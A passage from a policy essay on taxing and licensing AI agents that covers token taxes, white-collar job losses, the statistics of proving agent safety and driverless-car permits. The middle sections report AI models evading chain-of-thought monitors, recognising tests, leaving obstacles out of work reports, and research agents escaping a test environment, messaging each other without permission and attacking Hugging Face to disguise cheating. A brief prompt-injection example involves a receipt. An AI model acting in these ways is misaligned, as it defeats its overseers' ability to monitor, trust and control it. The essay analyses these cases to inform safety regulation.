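In the United States, the 2026 proposals mostly target AI companies. Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes, but only four fall on employers who automate: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. A token tax has received more attention. Tokens are the small units of text that developers use to measure and charge for the use of a model. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on this use at the point of sale.

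Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in August. Its rates start at 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue and rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). In September Senator Mark Kelly proposed three taxes to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's plan focuses on data centres. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for.

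| Sponsor | The charge | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher; rates rise when unemployment goes above 5% | Jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Kelly | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms | Job programmes, small businesses, and unemployment benefits of at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks |
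| Sanders | A one-time tax, paid in shares, that gives the government half of each AI company with annual sales above $200 million | Dividends to taxpayers, education, health care and housing |
| Wyden | Smaller tax benefits for new data centres, and a new excise tax | Help for affected communities and workers |

None of these would require anyone to get permission to deploy an agent, and they wouldn't slow deployment much. If the insurer pays $5,000 a year for the tokens that do one handler's work, a 2% tax adds $100. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said the company would be willing to pay 10%, which would add $500. No insurer would keep a $60,000 employee to avoid that. A small tax may stop projects that were barely worth doing, but the projects that displace the most people tend to save far more than the tax.

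Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should both slow job loss and fund a jobs programme. The more the tax slows job loss, the less it can raise for the programme, because firms that keep their staff buy fewer tokens. Tying the rate to unemployment has the advantage of bringing in money when people need jobs, but the rate would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI.

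The existing tax code gives the bill's sponsors a better argument. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes the tax as a way to help cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate a job. An American employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on a handler's wages, or $4,590 on $60,000, and nothing comparable on an agent. The case for removing that difference doesn't depend on a theory about borrowing or hidden skills. But removing it would take either a token tax much higher than 2% or, more simply, a lower payroll tax.

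It is also hard to define what the government would tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Kelly's bill avoids tokens by taxing "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data, which the tax columnist Leahey (2026) called odd. The size of a file has nothing to do with how many people lose their jobs. A generated picture of three megabytes would count as 300 units, while a letter refusing a family's claim would fit into one.

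The House bill has a different weakness with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company that deploys one would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer could try to avoid the tax by letting staff leave without replacing them and saying that it deployed the agent to answer customers faster.

### Jobs that employers never filled

By late 2026 there were signs of displacement in office work. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly stopped hiring office workers rather than dismissed them.

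The report names AI as a possible cause, but the timing gives some reason to doubt it. ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023, and nobody could yet buy an agent that did an office worker's job. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure is also right only if the old trend would have continued. AI may well explain more of the later decline than of its start, but we can't tell how much from the total.

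Call centres are a narrower and more convincing case, since chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, however, the industry's own association says contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

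Revelio Labs also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. In economists' models, a move like this ends the transition. If agents take over sales and office work next, the same workers will have to go through another one.

The missing hires matter even more for the choice of tax. A layoff tax does nothing for a graduate whom no insurer ever hired, and it may make things worse, because employers who have to pay to dismiss people will be more careful about hiring them. The models are not much help here, because Guerreiro and colleagues would tax robots to protect older workers who can't change occupation, and they assume that the young will adapt. If the young are the ones losing out, cheaper training and lower taxes on hiring look more useful than a tax on automation.

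### Refusing permission to protect jobs

A few authorities and unions have gone further than a tax and kept machines out. When they also cite safety, the conditions for ending the refusal help show whether safety is the reason, because a safety rule should end, or at least loosen, once the machine has a good enough safety record.

India's refusal had no such condition. Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, ruled out driverless cars in 2017 and again in December 2023, and said openly that they would take drivers' jobs. India has around 170,000 road deaths a year, so a minister deciding on safety grounds would at least want to know whether the cars crash less often, but Gadkari's objection would apply even if they never crashed. His position is honest, but if the cars did prove safer on Indian roads, keeping them out to protect jobs would mean more road deaths.

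American dockworkers got a similar result by contract. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at ports from Maine to Texas, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a new agreement in February 2025. The agreement bars fully automated terminals until 2030 and lets employers add partly automated cranes if they hire another worker for each one. Donald Trump had backed the union before the deal, saying that the savings from automation did not justify the harm to workers. The union has also warned that hackers could attack automated ports, but the hiring requirement does not reduce that risk, so protecting jobs was clearly the main reason for it.

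California's truck bills are harder to classify. In 2023 and 2024, with strong support from the Teamsters union, legislators passed bills requiring a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. Supporters talked mostly about safety, which is a reasonable concern with a 36-tonne truck. The 2023 bill also required the state to report on how the trucks affected both safety and employment before legislators considered removing the operators. It set no crash rate at which the requirement would end, so a truck with an excellent record might have needed an operator for as long as drivers' jobs were at risk. Safety seems to have been a real reason for the bills, but also partly a way to justify protecting jobs.

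Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. In the first veto, he argued that the state's vehicle regulator already had the power to deal with safety, and told the labour agency to look for ways to reduce the effect on jobs. Drivers got much less protection than they wanted, but it was sensible to give the two problems to different agencies. If safety is used as cover for protecting jobs, people who notice will trust the next safety warning less.

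### One tax for two different harms

A tax on automation applies equally to safe and dangerous agents. For example, a claims agent might never make a mistake but displace staff, at an uncompensated cost of $200,000, while another agent might displace nobody but cause an expected $2 million in harm from fraud against strangers. If each earns its owner $500,000, society should want only the first. A tax of $200,000 on each would leave both in use, and a tax high enough to stop the second would also stop the first.

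A token tax can even discourage safety. An insurer that has another model check every refusal uses more tokens, so it owes more tax than a rival that checks nothing.

Supporters of an automation tax can answer that it shouldn't be expected to make agents safe. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed in the 1950s that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has goals. In the example, a $200,000 charge for displacement, combined with either a separate $2 million charge for expected harm or a safety test, would keep the good agent and stop the bad one. The same reasoning applies within tax policy. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for the Brookings Institution, want to distinguish AI that people consume as a final service from AI that firms use to produce something else. A tax on a personal agent that books someone's holiday works like an ordinary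 sales tax. A tax on the insurer's claims agent changes how the insurer produces its service, so it needs a special justification, such as workers being unable to borrow.

This answer preserves the case for an automation tax but abandons the idea that economic readiness could replace demonstrated safety as the condition for deployment. It also depends on legislators passing more than one law. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, expects job losses to crowd out other concerns about AI, because voters notice when they or their neighbours lose work and politicians are used to promising to protect jobs. Safety advocates may be tempted to ally with threatened workers, as some did when they sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for a California safety bill in 2024. The workers would bring votes that safety advocates lack, but they could also settle for a jobs guarantee and leave the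 alliance before anyone had agreed on a safety test.

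## Can an agent's safety be shown before it is used?

Licensing works only if a developer can show, before anyone uses an agent, that it will rarely do serious harm. A large enough trial can provide this evidence for frequent, small mistakes, but testing alone can't provide it for rare disasters, largely because estimating how often a rare event happens takes too many test runs.

### How much a clean test proves

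Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its runs. Its chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline case is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, the limit already applied to Utah's first 250 patients, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

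After 10,000 clean runs, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and an agent that does a million runs a day could fail 300 times a day. This is an upper bound, and the agent may be much better. But to be confident that the agent will fail no more than once a day on average, an authority needs to see three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them fails. Regulators of driverless cars face the same problem, with miles driven instead of runs.

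A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is a big improvement, but if the test had 200 cases (an invented number), a true rate of 1.5% would still fit the result. That rate is far too high for a model that thousands of companies run all day.

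The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent, and they usually aren't. Testers often repeat the same scenarios, and the second clean run of a scenario adds little to the first. A standard correction is

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the results within a scenario agree. If 10,000 runs come from 100 scenarios and r is 0.5, they are worth only about 198 independent runs. The ceiling rises from 300 failures a day to around 15,000.

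The assumption also fails in real use, because all copies of the claims agent share one model and therefore its errors, and fraudsters repeat any trick that works. Once the developer changes the model, the earlier runs are evidence about a different agent.

A single-try score can be misleading even on very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every repeat and every variant right. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models should do better on ordinary work. However, 73% of the wrong answers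 were errors in visual perception, and the claims agent spends much of its time on photographs of freezers and receipts.

The exam tests single answers, whereas an agent has to get many steps right in a row. An agent that got each step right 97% of the time, and didn't correct its mistakes, would finish a 20-step task without an error only 54% of the time.

### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

A test can support the claim that an agent lacks a dangerous ability, that it has the ability but behaves well, or that safeguards would stop it if it behaved badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for that model, covers tests of all three kinds.

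The most reassuring argument for a model's safety is that it lacks the ability to do harm, since a model that can't write a computer virus won't do so by accident or at a criminal's request. But testers can show only that they failed to bring out a harmful ability, and a customer with better tools may succeed. Developers also become less able to make this argument as their models improve. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' system card. The company therefore has to rely on the models' good behaviour and on safeguards to prevent hacking.

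Safeguards come in layers, and a good test turns some off to see whether the others still work. The biosecurity group SecureBio did this before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant rarely refused a set of risky requests when OpenAI's separate biology filters were off. Variants with the full production safeguards refused them all, so the filters accounted for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio told OpenAI about this, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

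This is a success for testing before release, and the testing took only 18 days from first access to final report. The result is weaker evidence that the model would refuse dangerous requests outside that test, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed.

A safety case combines such results into one argument. For a cyberattack that nobody ordered, it might multiply three probabilities:

P(attack) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

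Suppose the model is certainly able to carry out an attack, has a 1% chance of trying at some point in a year, and would get past the safeguards 2% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is then one in 5,000 a year. A reviewer should be most suspicious of the 2% figure. If the testers measured it on clumsy attempts, it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a model that would actually try, which may also be good at hiding what it does. If the safeguards stop only half of that model's attempts, the chance is one in 200, or 25 times higher.

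OpenAI's results make this a practical concern. Developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. Mowshowitz notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-6 Astra system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show about the model's behaviour outside them.

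Ability tests hold up better than behaviour tests when the subject knows it is being tested. A driving test is useful even though drivers know they are taking it, because they can't fake being able to park, but they can keep to the speed limit just for the half hour of the test. A model could, in principle, fail an ability test on purpose.

The size of the problem depends on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it knows that it is in a test. If it recognises a fraction a of tests, the testers will measure

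1% × (1 − a)

At 41%, they would measure 0.59%, which is too low but still a useful warning. At 99%, they would measure 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. The Apollo figure is therefore not very alarming by itself, unless models recognise a test most easily when it tempts them to do something terrible. That seems quite likely, since such scenarios often look contrived.

The figure also leaves out any awareness of being tested that the model did not show. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra sometimes knew it was being tested without showing it, and that without a change of course it is safe to assume future Astra models will always know. This goes beyond the evidence, but a licensing authority should probably plan for it. More runs would not help, because even three million clean ones would show only how the model behaves in tests.

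A model that often recognises tests can still fail some of them. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol left known obstacles out of their work reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. An insurer's agent that did this might refuse a claim because it could not open a receipt, without mentioning the receipt. Monitoring a model's actions may also be more reliable than monitoring its written reasoning. Forkast reports that monitoring actions worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

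### Agents that are safe alone and unsafe in a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager and eight programmers all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both.

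Teams of agents sacrificed safety much more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower on safety, the smallest gap of the five models. A good result for a single agent, or even for a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to what a team will do.

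Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole program, and when they found harm, they more often explained it away or left it to another agent. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for safety and providing a written safety specification brought most teams close to the single agent's level.

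The study covers only Claude models, on tasks designed to make goals conflict, so an ordinary customer should not expect a 59-point gap. But the gap is a good reason not to approve a team of agents by approving each one separately. Allianz's system for spoiled food claims has seven specialised agents, and even if each passed its own tests, that would not show whether any of them checks the decision as a whole.

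Few developers publish even the seven reports. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covered 30 agents and found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them. The developers may have run tests, but customers can't evaluate unpublished results. The largest developers publish much more, though mainly about their models and often too late for anyone to object before release. For example, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

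### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking ability got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack another company. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, took part. But most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

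OpenAI took about a week to find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found the evidence on July 20, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

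A licence for public release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI would never have applied for one for its research model. The harm also happened during the kind of safety test that a licensing law would require. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test because testers can only find out what a model can do by letting it try. A law that requires more of these tests without setting conditions for running them could make such accidents more likely.

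The incident also shows that counting each agent as an independent trial can be badly wrong. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work separately. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that investigated the incident, found that these agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

So the first check has to come before release. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it, and the SAFE AI draft would also require tests before internal use. Even this may be too late, because OpenAI's agents began to communicate without permission in May, while the company was still training them. Since there is no finished model to approve at that stage, an authority could instead approve the place where training happens, as inspectors do with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and check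 its isolation and monitoring before training starts.

### Proofs, limits and evaluators inside the laboratory

Besides testing, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a certain property and have a computer check every step of the proof. For the claims agent, they might prove that the payment program can never pay out more than $1 million a day. The proof would cover every possible input, including types of fraud that nobody has thought of yet, so the 3/n rule would not apply.

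Researchers completed a proof of this kind in 2009 for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof took experts years, but AI should make such proofs much less work. Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has already helped produce formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

However, the proof would cover the payment program, not the model. Nobody knows how to state "refuses only invalid claims" precisely enough to prove it of a large neural network. A proof also depends on its assumptions. If the agent could send refunds through another system, the $1 million limit would protect much less. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used routes that OpenAI had failed to close.

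Limits on what an agent may access are valuable even without a proof. Syed and colleagues include them among the defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a claimant could put an order to approve the claim in tiny print on a receipt. In a benchmark that Syed and colleagues cite, such attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. Newer models may do better, but an insurer with a firm payment limit doesn't need its agent to resist every attack.

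A payment limit like those in the staged plan would also reduce the claims agent's expected harm. If the $1 million daily limit kept the loss from a fraud to $5 million, expected harm would fall from $1.4 million to $950,000 a year. Nearly all of the remaining harm would come from wrongful refusals, which a trial can measure. I think a competent insurer could demonstrate that such an agent is safe.

 

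Frontier models are much harder to limit. Security teams want a model that can find flaws in real computer systems, so a model that can't access any real systems is of little use to them.

Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see evidence that never appears in a system card. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including their raw reasoning. From these, the two groups learned that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to make their cheating look legitimate, which final scores would not have revealed. Press accounts had suggested that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but the agents could already produce answers.

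But OpenAI requested the investigation and restricted it to July 7 to 13, although the trouble had begun in May. Evaluators based permanently in the laboratory could follow a model from the start of training, if they could choose what to examine and publish criticism without the company's consent. They could also check whether tests resemble real work closely enough that a model cannot tell the difference. They still could not observe a rare failure before it happened, so their access would improve a safety case but not replace the limits.

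### How safe is safe enough

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, which makes it hard to set criteria for acceptable risk. More research would help an authority estimate the harm, but deciding how much harm to accept is political. Officials should make that decision before they see the results, for the same reason that they should set the conditions of a stage before it begins.

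Suppose the limit for the claims agent is $1 million of expected harm a year. In a trial on 10,000 past claims, outside reviewers find 50 wrongful refusals. The best estimate of yearly harm is the $950,000 above, so the agent passes. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 63 in 10,000, which would bring the harm to about $1.19 million. An authority that requires 95% confidence should refuse permission or ask for a larger trial. To pass at that confidence level on the same 10,000 claims, the agent could make no more than 40 wrongful refusals. A law that sets a limit therefore needs to set a confidence level too.

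It also matters whether the limit applies to each agent or to all agents together. If it applies to each agent, and 1,000 insurers each deploy one that just meets it, the total harm is $1 billion a year. If they all use the same model, much of that harm could happen at once.

A fixed limit can also be too strict. If the insurer's staff wrongly refuse one claim in 100, an agent that wrongly refuses one in 200 would halve the harm, and an authority that rejected it for exceeding the limit would keep the worse system in place. For ordinary uses, the fairest test seems to be comparing the agent with the people who now do the job, with a separate cap on the damage one fault could do in a day.

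Testing alone can't practically show that an agent is safe from catastrophic failures. Aviation rules, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. Showing this through flight tests would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers instead rely on backup parts that fail in ways they understand, but nobody understands a frontier model that well.

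An authority could use the method without setting a number. Safety standards already contain goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", an example from Ziosi and colleagues. For a frontier model, the rule might be that no single failure can let it cause a catastrophe, and that the safety case must hold even if the model recognised every behaviour test. A developer would then need at least two safeguards that fail for different reasons, and outside evaluators would try to break each with the other switched off. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed this test on biology, because it rarely refused anything once the filters were off. The updated variant might have passed, if its refusals held up on requests that OpenAI had not seen.

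## Driverless cars: the closest test of permission in stages

A driverless car is an AI agent that operates among strangers who never agreed to take part. Some regulators have permitted these cars in stages for over a decade, while others have allowed much the same cars on the road with hardly any conditions.

### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) dates the rules for testing with a driver to September 2014 and the rules for driverless testing and public use to April 2018.

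| Step | Who grants it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests on any public road, with a person at the wheel |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with nobody at the wheel, within approved places, hours and speeds |
| Pilot passenger service | CPUC, if the company has the matching DMV testing permit | Free rides |
| Deployment | DMV | Commercial or public use, within approved limits |
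| Paid passenger service | CPUC, if the company has a DMV deployment permit | Rides for a fare, with or without a safety driver |

The limits on each permit work much like the payment caps for the insurance agent. CPUC (2022) first let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for rides with a safety driver. Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, could operate only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, on selected San Francisco streets. Waymo, a sister company of Google, could drive at any hour and at up to 65 miles an hour. Neither could operate in heavy fog or rain.

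Few companies have reached the later steps. In autumn 2026 the California DMV listed 26 companies with permission to test with a driver, six with permission to test without one and four with permission to deploy. Some of the 26 may never have wanted to run a driverless service, so these counts don't show how many companies tried to advance and failed.

In April 2026 the state made the steps stricter. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires a safety case and, for ordinary cars, 50,000 miles in each of the two testing phases. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. American drivers cause roughly one reported injury per 1.3 million miles, so by the 3/n rule, 100,000 miles without an injury would not rule out a car that injures people almost 40 times as often. Most of the evidence therefore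 has to come from the safety case.

The DMV then has to decide whether the car poses an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out. So the state has a licensing system without the kind of written standard that critics of AI licensing say AI would need. It has still issued permits, but an applicant can't work out in advance how safe its car must be.

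The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that need fresh approval, including a new type of road, a new area, longer hours and an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed. New driving software isn't on the list, so a company can replace the software that drives its cars and keep the licence, as long as the new software adds no function that the application left out.

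### Arizona, Texas and federal law

Arizona relies on a written statement from the company. Since 2018, a company that wants to run cars without a driver has had to certify that the cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Some of that gap is because San Francisco is a much harder place to drive.

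Texas passed a law in 2017 that treated a driverless car much like any other, provided it had insurance and a recording device and could obey traffic law. The law also stopped cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature added a state authorisation for commercial driverless services, which the state can suspend. The authorisation is based mainly on the company's own statements. Carrier Atlas describes California's approach as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states.

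Federal law covers how vehicles are built and leaves driver licensing to the states, so a car that drives itself is hard to assign to either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall once it finds a defect. For nearly a decade it has also invited companies to publish safety self-assessments before launch, but Covington notes that these are voluntary, that NHTSA doesn't approve them, and that companies have tended to send general descriptions of their products. A House bill of early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. That would be an improvement on general descriptions, but it would amount to a licence only if an official had to accept the safety case before the cars were deployed.

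California's rules may not last in their present form. Federal and state politicians have promised to overturn them, and the Teamsters union has promised to sue.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer standard than California does. It requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make roads safer. The wording resembles the test British courts already use for dangerous driving, which is whether someone drove far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

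The British standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than an average-driver standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as drivers in general, a car that was 30% safer than average would pass an average-driver test but fail the British one. Nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so officials will have to estimate it.

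The act also divides up responsibility. A vehicle needs authorisation, and a named company has to answer for how it drives. If nobody in the car is ready to take over, the operator needs a licence too. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for most of what the car does while driving itself. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet to compare with California's.

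### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016 RAND worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. For a fleet with no fatal crash at all, the 3/n rule puts the distance needed to show that it is no worse at

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before driverless cars are released. Even with no fatal crashes, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

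Proving that the cars are better takes much longer. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54.5 deaths and the better cars about 43.6. Chance alone can easily move the lower count by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of about 11 is just large enough to rule out luck at 95% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the bell curve behind such estimates is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism is fair for counts between zero and ten, the range that paper's own method covers, but the error is small at 44 deaths.

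RAND was right that nobody would drive such distances as a test. Waymo's cars have now driven about 270 million miles without a driver, very close to RAND's smallest figure, but they did so as part of a taxi service. Most of the evidence that regulators wanted before deployment therefore came only after it began.

### The cost of waiting for a better car

A year later, RAND published a study that instead favored earlier deployment. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modeled American road deaths in hundreds of possible futures, varying how fast the cars spread and improve. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of them. The difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, and more than half a million in some futures.

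A simpler example with invented numbers shows what produces the result. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and driverless cars take over another 2% of driving each year after launch. The cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve by eight percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. If the state allows them now, they prevent about 137,000 deaths over the next 20 years. If it waits ten years for the 90% car, they prevent about 40,000 over the same 20 years.

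Only about 26,000 of those 137,000 lives would be saved in the first decade, while the cars are still imperfect. The rest would be saved later, because a ten-year head start would have put far more good cars on the road. The result therefore depends heavily on how people react. If waiting made the public trust the cars so much that adoption was three and a half times as fast, the two policies would save about the same number of lives. The early launch would also lose most of its head start if a terrible crash in the third year led to a long ban.

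The example also assumes that engineers can improve the cars just as fast in testing as in service. If the cars learn mainly from real traffic, a possibility RAND considered, waiting does even more harm.

A harder problem is that the 10% policy requires someone to know that the car is 10% safer. Proving that from deaths would take about 22 billion miles by the method behind the 5-billion-mile figure, or a thousand years for RAND's hundred cars. A regulator would have to judge by less serious crashes, which are frequent enough to measure, and hope that a car that avoids those also avoids fatal ones. If that judgment is wrong and the car is 10% more dangerous than a human driver, an early launch causes extra deaths until someone notices.

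Starting with a small fleet would limit the damage from a wrong guess, but the cars would spread more slowly, which would give up part of the head start.

### What Cruise told the DMV

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city had objected that the cars blocked fire engines. By then, Cruise had passed every step in the table. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

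On October 2 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision and failed to detect where she was. Regulators normally want a car to move out of traffic after a problem, and California requires companies to explain how their cars will do it.

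Cruise met DMV officials the next day. By the DMV's account, the company showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

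Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it at meetings with regulators, but a poor internet connection had interfered with playback. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging, because they wanted the video to show it. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists one of Cruise's permits, marked as suspended.

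The permits hadn't prevented the crash, and a realistic test probably wouldn't have either, because few testers would think of a pedestrian thrown under the car by somebody else. But the permits did let the state take the cars off the road without waiting for a lawsuit or proving a crime. The DMV still took three weeks to act, because it depended on Cruise to tell it what the company's video of the crash showed. An authority that moves an AI agent between stages of permission based on its record has the same weakness if the company keeps the logs. Britain's criminal penalty for withholding safety information is one remedy, and giving the authority direct access to the recordings would be another.

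### Waymo's record and the fair comparison

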